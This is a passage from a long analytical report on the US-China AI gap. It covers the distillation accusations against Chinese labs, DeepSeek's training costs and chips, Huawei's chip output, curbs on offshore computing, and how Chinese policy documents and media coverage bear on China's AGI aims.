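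Private companies also write in the style of intelligence agencies. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security firm Recorded Future, used graded terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly", and put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones in May 2025. The firm based that figure on public leaderboard ratings, so a reader who took it as confirmation of the leaderboards from secret sources would be counting the same evidence twice.

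Some analysts think the gap between American and Chinese AI is the wrong thing to measure. In *Red Lines*, a June risk assessment for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. He thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This is a good argument for testing whether models have reached particular danger thresholds, but it doesn't help predict when they will.

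Remler also notes that a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to assist intelligence work. He argues that no company could refuse a request from the Communist Party, though he concedes that practical friction slows military adoption. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says his research finds China well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. The law shows what the state could demand from Moonshot or DeepSeek, but analysts need procurement records, intercepted messages or cases like the one in Chengdu to learn what the army actually uses.

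Remler complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late. He wanted assessments within 72 hours of a release. The joint results on Kimi K3 came out seven days after Moonshot announced the model.

### The distillation accusations

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of extracting reasoning that OpenAI's models hide from users. OpenAI made similar allegations to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the State Department sent a cable that spring instructing diplomats to raise the matter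 with foreign governments. The cable named the same three companies, so it may have been based largely on Anthropic's report.

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the US agencies responsible for electronic intelligence (NSA), civilian cybersecurity (CISA) and federal investigations (FBI). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also alleged that the companies had hidden their identity and location behind resellers and shared accounts, because American developers do not allow such use.

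The agencies said that DeepSeek had used outputs from American models to train R1 and V3, and that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By mid-2026, Z.ai had drawn on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for reasoning skills, according to the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

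Two days later, Anthropic published a 145-page report with much higher counts than in February. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*, The Free Press Journal and Anthropic's February statement. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
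|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No comparable count |
| Alibaba | Not among those accused | More than 151 million from May to July |

Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work. In Moonshot's case, the allegation covers nearly 300,000 requests over ten days. If the allegation is true, some tests are less trustworthy, because an evaluator who sends questions to a developer's service can't be certain which model answers them. Running the published weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoids this problem.

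### How strong is the published evidence?

For each company, the agencies listed American models, periods and skills, but they provided no logs or internal documents that an outsider could check. Some entries are hard to reconcile with known dates. The agencies said that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or have merged several periods. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These oddities don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

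Anthropic gave more detail, but it alone holds the records. It is also hard to tell from usage records why someone sent a request, as the speakers in Latent Space's *SAIL Live #6* discussed. The agencies themselves said MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for ordinary software work. Some of the exchanges in the table may therefore never have become training data.

The best independent support comes from Chinese sources. GSMinfo's Russian-language article *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае* reports that Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese developers were training models on answers from ChatGPT and other American systems. Together with the companies' records, this makes it very likely that distillation happened at several laboratories,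 although the figures for its exact scale still rely on Anthropic's account.

China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Chinese officials also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and argued that many AI companies use distillation, The Korea Times reported. This argument defends the technique but does not address the alleged false accounts. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions.

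China then opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to the news site The Information, as relayed by NDTV Profit. The investigations reportedly followed the claim that the companies had passed sensitive user requests to Claude. If the report is right, Chinese officials took at least that claim seriously. We still can't tell whether they had known about the distillation, because they could have tolerated copying and still objected to Chinese surveillance data reaching an American company.

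### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped build the open Olmo models, accepts that some Chinese laboratories have abused access to American models. In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he objects to calling this a "distillation attack", because most of the industry distils. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly". Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. Lambert thinks the wrongdoing is evading the rules on access and extracting reasoning that a developer meant to hide.

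He also doubts that the copying matters as much as the agencies claim. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it general abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it to imitate good answers, and another model's outputs are most useful at this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model has to generate these attempts itself, which uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. A laboratory that has collected Claude's answers therefore still needs its own chips.

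In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert thought the volume of Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges was still large enough that it could meaningfully improve a model, though he did not call it a crucial factor. The two had about 16.4 million exchanges combined in Anthropic's February figures. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

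Anthropic's later figures weaken that last judgement. DeepSeek's alleged traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February. But DeepSeek had already previewed V4 in April, so the July traffic can't explain that model.

The sources conflict most clearly over Kimi K3. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 before Anthropic's September report, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Moonshot attributed the model's gains to changes in its architecture. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judged in August that Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect Kimi K3, which was released 37 days after it. Moonshot could have collected a great deal of data in that time and used some of it in the final stages of training. In that case, the agencies' statement would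 be accurate, but the effect on Kimi K3 would be small.

Other practitioners share Lambert's general view. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on his experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, while reinforcement learning produces the large gains. But the sceptics are not all independent, since Ding refers his readers to Lambert on this question. Lambert also has a stake, because the open models he works on use distillation and harsh restrictions could hurt them.

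Three kinds of evidence could show how much Chinese progress depends on American models. The most direct would be an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one copy was trained on outputs from American models. The difference in their scores would measure the benefit of those outputs at that stage of training.

Researchers could also compare laboratories. If copying were the main cause of success, the laboratories that copied most should tend to do best, after adjusting for chips and staff. The available figures don't show this pattern. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot made the strongest Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in both July and November. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover only Claude and don't measure how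 well each company used the answers.

A third test is what happens when access stops. The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, predicts in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that a complete cut-off would set some of them back temporarily. He expects independent companies to suffer more than large technology groups, which have plenty of their own data. If he is right, Moonshot and Z.ai should slow down for a while and then recover. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the strategy, the slowdown should last and affect Alibaba too.

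### DeepSeek's chips and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 technical report gives a training cost of $5.576 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market, so the run would have taken about 57 days. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the full cost of building a frontier model.

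In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both sets of figures could be right, because a laboratory can own 50,000 chips, use 4 percent of them for its final training run and need the rest for experiments and customers. The larger figures are more relevant to whether a small company could repeat DeepSeek's success.

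The origin of DeepSeek's chips remains in dispute. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, which the United States had banned from export to China. The official gave no count or documents. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used legally acquired H800s, but Nvidia had an interest in denying that its banned chips had reached DeepSeek.

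The September advisory also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost" of distilled data. The data itself was probably inexpensive. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, less than 5 percent of the $5.6 million. The objection is much stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent on building the models that produced the answers. In that sense, every developer that learns from a stronger model, including American ones, avoids some of the cost of building it.

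### How many chips can Huawei make?

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated about 800,000. Part of the difference may be that Kessler spoke of production capacity, while SemiAnalysis included chips that Huawei could assemble from a stock of silicon made earlier by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Incentives may also matter, since a low figure makes export controls look effective, while Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell more in China, gained from presenting Huawei as a strong rival.

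Forecasters also need to know how much each chip can do. For low-precision arithmetic, Tom's Hardware lists 2 petaflops (2 × 10^15 operations per second) for Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT and 35 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin R200 on dense workloads. By this measure, one Rubin equals about 17 Ascends. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, which would equal about 470 Rubins in raw arithmetic if they all matched the 950DT. Memory, connections and software can change the result considerably, but a forecast based only on the number of chips would greatly overstate Huawei's position.

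Chinese practitioners told visitors much the same at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. They repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones, and one called them "less than H100" (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Adapting models to Chinese hardware also takes up engineers' time. The visitors also cite projections from Congress that China will match Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, in 2028.

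Chinese laboratories can make progress without chips equal to American ones. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware, and Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. But Paul Triolo, a consultant who inspected Huawei's new system in Shanghai, expected Moonshot to keep its largest training runs on Nvidia chips as long as it could get them.

### Offshore computing and the November delays

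Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Shanghai visitors, concluded that frontier training in China still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation or similar chips, which laboratories used through partners abroad. This makes the laboratories seriously vulnerable to restrictions on rented computing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, with a threshold equivalent to 750 H100s, according to GSMinfo.

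A week later Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. In The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, one anonymous source said that better safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model. The same person thought the new restrictions on offshore rentals could delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. People repeating the story often blamed the rule for the existing delay, but Reuters' sources did not.

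The rule's timetable supports this reading. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that guidance dated 1 December gives some operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission for services they already provide. Many existing rentals could therefore continue through the winter, but new capacity was harder to get. GSMinfo cites reports that Nvidia had told partners to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Moonshot had given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia.

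Moonshot appears more exposed than Z.ai. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or longer if it lost all overseas access. That person expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would arrive about a year after K3. The forecast is conditional on the loss of overseas access, and Moonshot was looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

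Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner than limiting computing, because it disrupts the fine-tuning behind intermediate releases. Limits on computing would hurt the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. This difference in timing could help forecasters separate the two causes. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and some existing rentals face their deadline in February, so a slowdown in intermediate releases between those dates would point mainly to the blocking of distillation. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November, based on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, which is more consistent with a setback than a halt.

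### Which way the errors run

Agencies investigate threats, so they publish much more about misconduct than about honest research. This probably leads readers to overestimate the role of copying in Chinese AI. The effect on capability forecasts is harder to predict. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, warned that distillation threatened to "close the gap", which encourages readers to expect rapid Chinese progress. But the claim that Chinese companies depend on copying encourages readers to expect stagnation once American companies stop it.

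American developers gain when governments restrict their competitors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares while Chinese models undercut its prices, and it has campaigned for tighter chip controls, most visibly in a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. Ding objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust knowledge that only it has. That is a fair reason to be cautious about Anthropic's claims of how important distillation is. Its interests are more mixed when it reports unauthorised access, because it had to admit that huge numbers of requests had got past its defences.

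People inside Chinese laboratories have motives too. A company with shares to sell is more comfortable blaming American restrictions for a late model than admitting a failed training run. Graylin found that Chinese contacts most often asked to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, so they have a reason to stress the harm restrictions do. Others may play down the harm to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

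Secrecy makes all these errors harder to correct. Outsiders can repeat a test of an open-weight model, but not the government analysis behind the statement that Beijing probably knew about the distillation.

Leaks are also prone to circular reporting. The Business Times, GSMinfo, VOA and Tom's Hardware all carried the Reuters story on Z.ai and Moonshot within about a week. Tom's Hardware changed the cause, reporting that Z.ai had allegedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. VOA added new interviews, including one with Triolo, but he had also written part of the Shanghai report, so his interview does not independently confirm that report. The account of Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe is better supported, because CNBC had already reported it and Reuters found its own source.

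### Where secret and official evidence proved right

Secret evidence can make a rival look weaker. Around 1960 many Americans feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By 1961 American spy satellites had given decision-makers reliable data showing that the lead did not exist. President Lyndon Johnson later said that the country had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". Recorded Future draws the comparison with AI, but it is limited because satellites could photograph missile sites, while no photograph can show how capable an unreleased model is.

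Officials were early and largely right about offshore computing. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, but would not say whether it had succeeded. A year later, practitioners in Shanghai described offshore access as the normal way to train frontier models. In November, a person familiar with Moonshot said the company preferred overseas providers and could not replace them with capacity in China. Because these people had different interests and different access to the facts, their agreement strengthens the claim that Chinese laboratories use offshore computing, but it does not establish how many chips DeepSeek itself has.

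Later evidence has also supported the accusation that Chinese laboratories trained on American models' answers. When OpenAI made it in early 2025, outsiders had little evidence to judge it by. Reuters has since found support for it in Chinese documents, and a source has blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly on defences against distillation, which would matter only to a laboratory that distils. Moonshot has reportedly begun using Google's and Meta's models because it is finding it harder to get answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

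## What do Chinese-language documents show about China's aims?

Reuters found support for the distillation accusations by reading Chinese papers, patents and job advertisements. Most outsiders who study Chinese documents want to know whether China is trying to build AGI quickly, which is harder to establish. If it is, the government could pool scarce chips in one laboratory and pay for training runs that no investor would fund, whereas a government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would leave laboratories to find their own money and computing power. Specialists who have read many of the same documents disagree about which of these aims China has.

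### The case that China is pursuing AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI, and that China and the West were "talking the same endgame". In a reply to American commentators who admired China's focus on practical uses, CSET argued that the country pursues applications and AGI at the same time, with state support and by several routes. Besides large language models, Chinese researchers work on brain-inspired systems, links between brains and computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting through robots and other machines in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025) presents the city as a springboard for the embodied approach. If one of these other routes succeeded, benchmarks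 for language models could fail to measure it.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Johnson (2025) builds a timeline from official texts. It begins in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. In 2018 Xi Jinping held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and called for disruptive breakthroughs. Local governments then started AGI programmes, beginning with a Beijing institute in 2020. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI+" Opinions, a programme for spreading AI through industry, science and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

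Johnson thinks deployment and frontier research support each other in this strategy. Deployment brings revenue and political legitimacy, and research brings control over the technology. On this view, officials' enthusiasm for AI in factories is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

Johnson's evidence is strongest at the local level. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures with the Chinese term for AGI in their title, covering shared computing power, open training data and ways to evaluate general intelligence. At the national level, he relies heavily on inference. None of the phrases he quotes from the AI+ Opinions, or from Xi's speeches of 2018 and 2025, contains the term, as he concedes for the 2018 speech. His argument is also hard to test, because if research and deployment both count as signs of an AGI strategy, it is difficult to imagine what a government without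 one would publish.

### The case that deployment comes first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke argued the opposite in September 2025, in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one, and that the leadership had not made AGI a national target. They relied on the AI+ initiative, discussions in Party journals and a 2024 Party resolution on reform. That resolution led to a law promising private companies stronger protection, which would be an odd step if the leadership were preparing a crash programme under state control. Both also want the United States to cooperate with China on AI risks, which is easier to argue for if China isn't racing.

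Earlier that year ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, had presented the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Sceptic. The Believer pointed out that the Politburo had stressed developing AGI in spring 2023. The Sceptic replied that the industry ministry had then included AGI alongside the metaverse in a funding round, whose projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips.

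The two also argued about money. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. The Sceptic calculated that this came to $28 billion a year, spread over everything from chips to new materials, while the American Stargate project was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing for AGI. The Believer blamed export controls for the lack of huge Chinese computing clusters. But by one estimate China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. The Sceptic argued that the chips were scattered among many small, underused centres because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to gather them in one place.

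ChinaTalk judged that the Sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. The verdict covered only what China intended, not what it could achieve, and ChinaTalk warned that the verdict might soon be out of date.

| Document | Read as pursuit of AGI | Read as deployment first |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | Johnson: general intelligence was a research goal from the start | ChinaTalk's Sceptic: the priorities were surveillance, self-driving cars and automation |
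| Politburo statement, spring 2023 | ChinaTalk's Believer: a shift to long-term AGI ambitions | The Sceptic: state media soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Johnson: a tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable | The same speech called for AI to merge with industry |
| AI+ Opinions, August 2025 | Johnson: applied AGI became a national benchmark | The Wire China: the government was promoting adoption |

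Neither side can settle the matter from public documents, because a secret programme would not appear in them. If official plans don't mention a Chinese Manhattan Project, that is weaker evidence against one than finding no sign of it in spending and chip purchases.

### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

Much of the disagreement concerns the term 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters are the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". Hannas and Chang trace the term to Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, and say Wang proposed it as a name for AGI. But the word order attaches "general" to "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the phrase can also describe any AI that handles many kinds of task.

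China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which appeared in March 2026 and runs to 2030, contains the term in a sentence about encouraging new techniques such as AI agents and embodied AI. The sentence ends:

探索通用人工智能发展路径

Word for word, this is "explore", "general(-purpose) artificial intelligence", "development", "path". Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the second term as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The writer Johanna Costigan chose "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. She argues that the Chinese term describes how widely people can use a tool, while American definitions of AGI usually compare a system with human intelligence.

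Her reading fits some other texts. A few months after the 2023 Politburo statement, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. In June 2024 China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper, wrote that AI had already entered the stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". The term here can only mean general-purpose AI, since the large models of 2024 could not do most human intellectual work.

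In the Five-Year Plan's clause, "artificial general intelligence" is probably the better translation, although "general-purpose AI" is better for the newspaper article of 2024. The clause uses the verb "explore", which suggests that the goal is still some way off. The next sentence promotes developing 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", alongside models for particular industries. Qian concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners treat AGI and general-purpose models as separate tracks. If the two terms meant the same thing, the planners would be telling researchers to look for a path to technology that the next sentence treats as already available.

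Even so, a Chinese official may not mean the same thing by AGI as an American developer. Qian says that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, has in mind machines that sense their physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to the results. CSET's reading of the term has also changed. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected "AGI" as too ambiguous. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the Chinese term to mean more broadly capable AI, which might turn out below, at or above human level. In the later interview, Hannas and Chang called the Chinese and English terms interchangeable and wanted to "put that issue to rest". The earlier account is more useful to a forecaster because it leaves open how capable the system would have to be.

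If the clause means AGI, the government has approved research towards it for the rest of the decade, and a forecaster might expect somewhat more money for robotics and other unconventional approaches. If it means general-purpose AI, it only continues to support technology that China already has and gives no information about human-level systems. Either way, the clause sets no deadline, budget or quantity of chips, so the choice of translation should hardly change a forecast date. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

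### How much weight a text deserves

The rank of the issuer helps distinguish a national priority from a local one. The CCP Central Committee's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) set the direction for the current five-year plan, and the national legislature turned it into a detailed outline the following March. Local governments then wrote their own versions. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued in July, is the south-western city's AI plan for the same five years. By 2030 the city wants more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents, and an AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan. The plan also promises major breakthroughs in core technologies, but gives no figure for them in its opening summary of goals. Officials can't check whether the city has achieved an unspecified breakthrough the way they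 can check its targets for adoption and industry size.

A familiar phrase in a new document is weak evidence of a new policy. Lower governments repeat national language, so fifty local plans with the same phrase may reflect one decision by the central government. National documents can also adopt local phrases. The Beijing city measures of 2023 called for "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能, and national planners used almost the same words three years later. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that many lines in the plan repeat the AI+ Opinions nearly verbatim.

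Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI, and she infers that Beijing regards it as a longer-term goal. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. That is hard to reconcile with Johnson's view that AGI was already a national benchmark in 2025.

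Leaders also speak differently to different audiences. In July 2026 Xi told an international conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", according to WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026). His remark to the Politburo about winning the advantage was for officials who had to carry out policy, so it is probably the better guide to domestic priorities, although the government chose to publish it too.

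Spending is more informative than wording because it is harder to fake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1:4, that Beijing is running a crash programme for AGI. A document might be 90 percent likely to mention exploring AGI if such a programme existed, and 60 percent likely if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these figures, 1.5, gives 1.5:4, which raises the probability only to 27 percent. An order to move 100,000 advanced chips to a single laboratory might be 50 percent likely with a crash programme and 5 percent likely without one. That ratio is 10, which would raise the probability from 20 to 71 percent. These percentages are invented to show why one large transfer of resources should outweigh many speeches.

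Much of the visible state money supports AI adoption and domestic chips. In DigiChina's collection, Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20 percent price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese processors. Both policies can help a laboratory that wants to build AGI, but neither requires laboratories to pursue it. In the same collection, Triolo points out that the Five-Year Plan also raises the possibility of very large computing clusters. If Beijing built one and gave a single developer most of its capacity, the Sceptic's argument about scattered chips would be much weaker.

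### What Chinese media left out of *AI 2027*

Censorship makes it difficult to interpret a topic's absence from Chinese-language documents. The best-documented example concerns *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an American company and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, race towards superintelligence. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study from the same month, examined nine items from the first days after publication: a news article, a discussion thread, two videos and five blog posts.

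AI Era, a popular technology account on WeChat, published the news article, which also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper. The article's summary of the timeline left out everything about China. One of the videos contained 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors and stopped before the part on the race with China. A blogger on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up to AI, joked that China already had, and removed the rivalry between the companies.

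Other writers found ways around the problem. One blogger called China "East Big" and covered the theft of American models and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers. Another presented the scenario as science fiction and even discussed Taiwan, but the piece had only 24 views two weeks later. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, users debated American chip restrictions and complained of bias against China. Judging by the study's descriptions, five of the nine items discussed the race between the countries in some form, and the other four mostly or entirely avoided it.

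The items were also copied from one another. Several described *AI 2027* as 76 pages long, although it has 71, a mistake that people who had counted the pages themselves would be unlikely to share. They also tended to pick out the same milestones. This is circular reporting in Chinese, so the nine items are not nine independent signs of Chinese opinion.

In a later study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) collected a larger sample of 61 mainland sources on *AI 2027* and three other Western essays. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent among sources on *AI 2027* and 18 percent among those on an essay by Dario Amodei that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay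 but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party.

Both studies conclude that authors and editors probably made these cuts themselves. The original of *AI 2027* remained accessible in China, and censors who wanted to suppress the subject would have been more likely to block it. Duff adds that Chinese readers may simply be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. He also estimates that Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* probably reached more than a million readers, which corrects the earlier impression that few people were paying attention.

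The 2025 study proposes using censorship as an early warning that Beijing has come to see AGI as a matter of national security. The likely signs would be more blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of discussion at home and an official line on the subject. Censorship is worth monitoring, but it could easily mislead. According to the same study, Chinese censors concentrate on material that might mobilise large numbers of people, so they could start blocking AGI forecasts because the audience had grown, even if research policy had not changed.

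### Ambitions, slogans and translations

Government plans describe what officials hope will happen, so a forecaster who treats each target as a likely result will usually expect too much. Some of the goals also receive little funding. ChinaTalk's Sceptic notes that China spent only about $300 million on a much-publicised AI "megaproject", which ended up supporting dozens of small research projects. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes the new Five-Year Plan as having many aspirations but few specifics.

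Borrowing official language can help companies and institutes win contracts, and it makes unusual research look useful to the state. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify work on AGI by presenting it as part of AI+. Analysts who search for the term "AGI" would miss some of this work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for example, reported a system that fed records of its own tool use back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. American developers would recognise this as a step towards AI that improves itself, but the institute described it as research on agents and tied it to the government's adoption targets.

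Researchers can also overestimate Chinese interest in AGI, because the term has commercial appeal. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes "Way to AGI", an online guide with more than two million visitors. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, and many of the others explain how to build simple chatbots and make money from them. A keyword search would count all of them as interest in AGI. CSET's thousands of documents show that the term is common in China, but not how many of the writers are trying to build AGI.

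English-speaking readers are further limited to what someone chose to translate. A team looking for Chinese work on AGI will translate different passages from a team looking for industrial policy, even if both translate accurately. Caixin Global (2026) found a "remarkably subdued" tone on AI in the same Five-Year Plan in which Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Readers can easily guard against selective quotation by reading the sentences before and after a quotation, which is also how they can tell which of the two translations of 通用人工智能 fits.

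### "Not focused on AGI" and the models of 2026

Some observers inferred that Chinese laboratories would not reach the frontier from the claim that Beijing was not racing to AGI. Events in 2026 count heavily against that inference. A later article in The Wire China says that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shocked people who had thought Chinese laboratories were neglecting the frontier or had fallen far behind. It attributes the mistake to analyses that took Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is possible and probably near. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria likewise said that the two models had dispelled the illusion of a growing American lead.

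The sceptics had not made that prediction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that some Chinese models already matched Western frontier performance, and ChinaTalk had excluded capability from its debate. The sceptics may still be right about the government's aims. Kimi K3 shows what Moonshot could build, but it would be just as mistaken to infer from the model that Beijing had secretly been racing all along.

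Commercial competition can produce strong models without a national AGI programme. Coding agents are valuable products that also speed up AI research, whatever their makers believe about AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. According to Fortune (2026), even the consumer internet company Meituan released a model, LongCat-2.0, that matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February.

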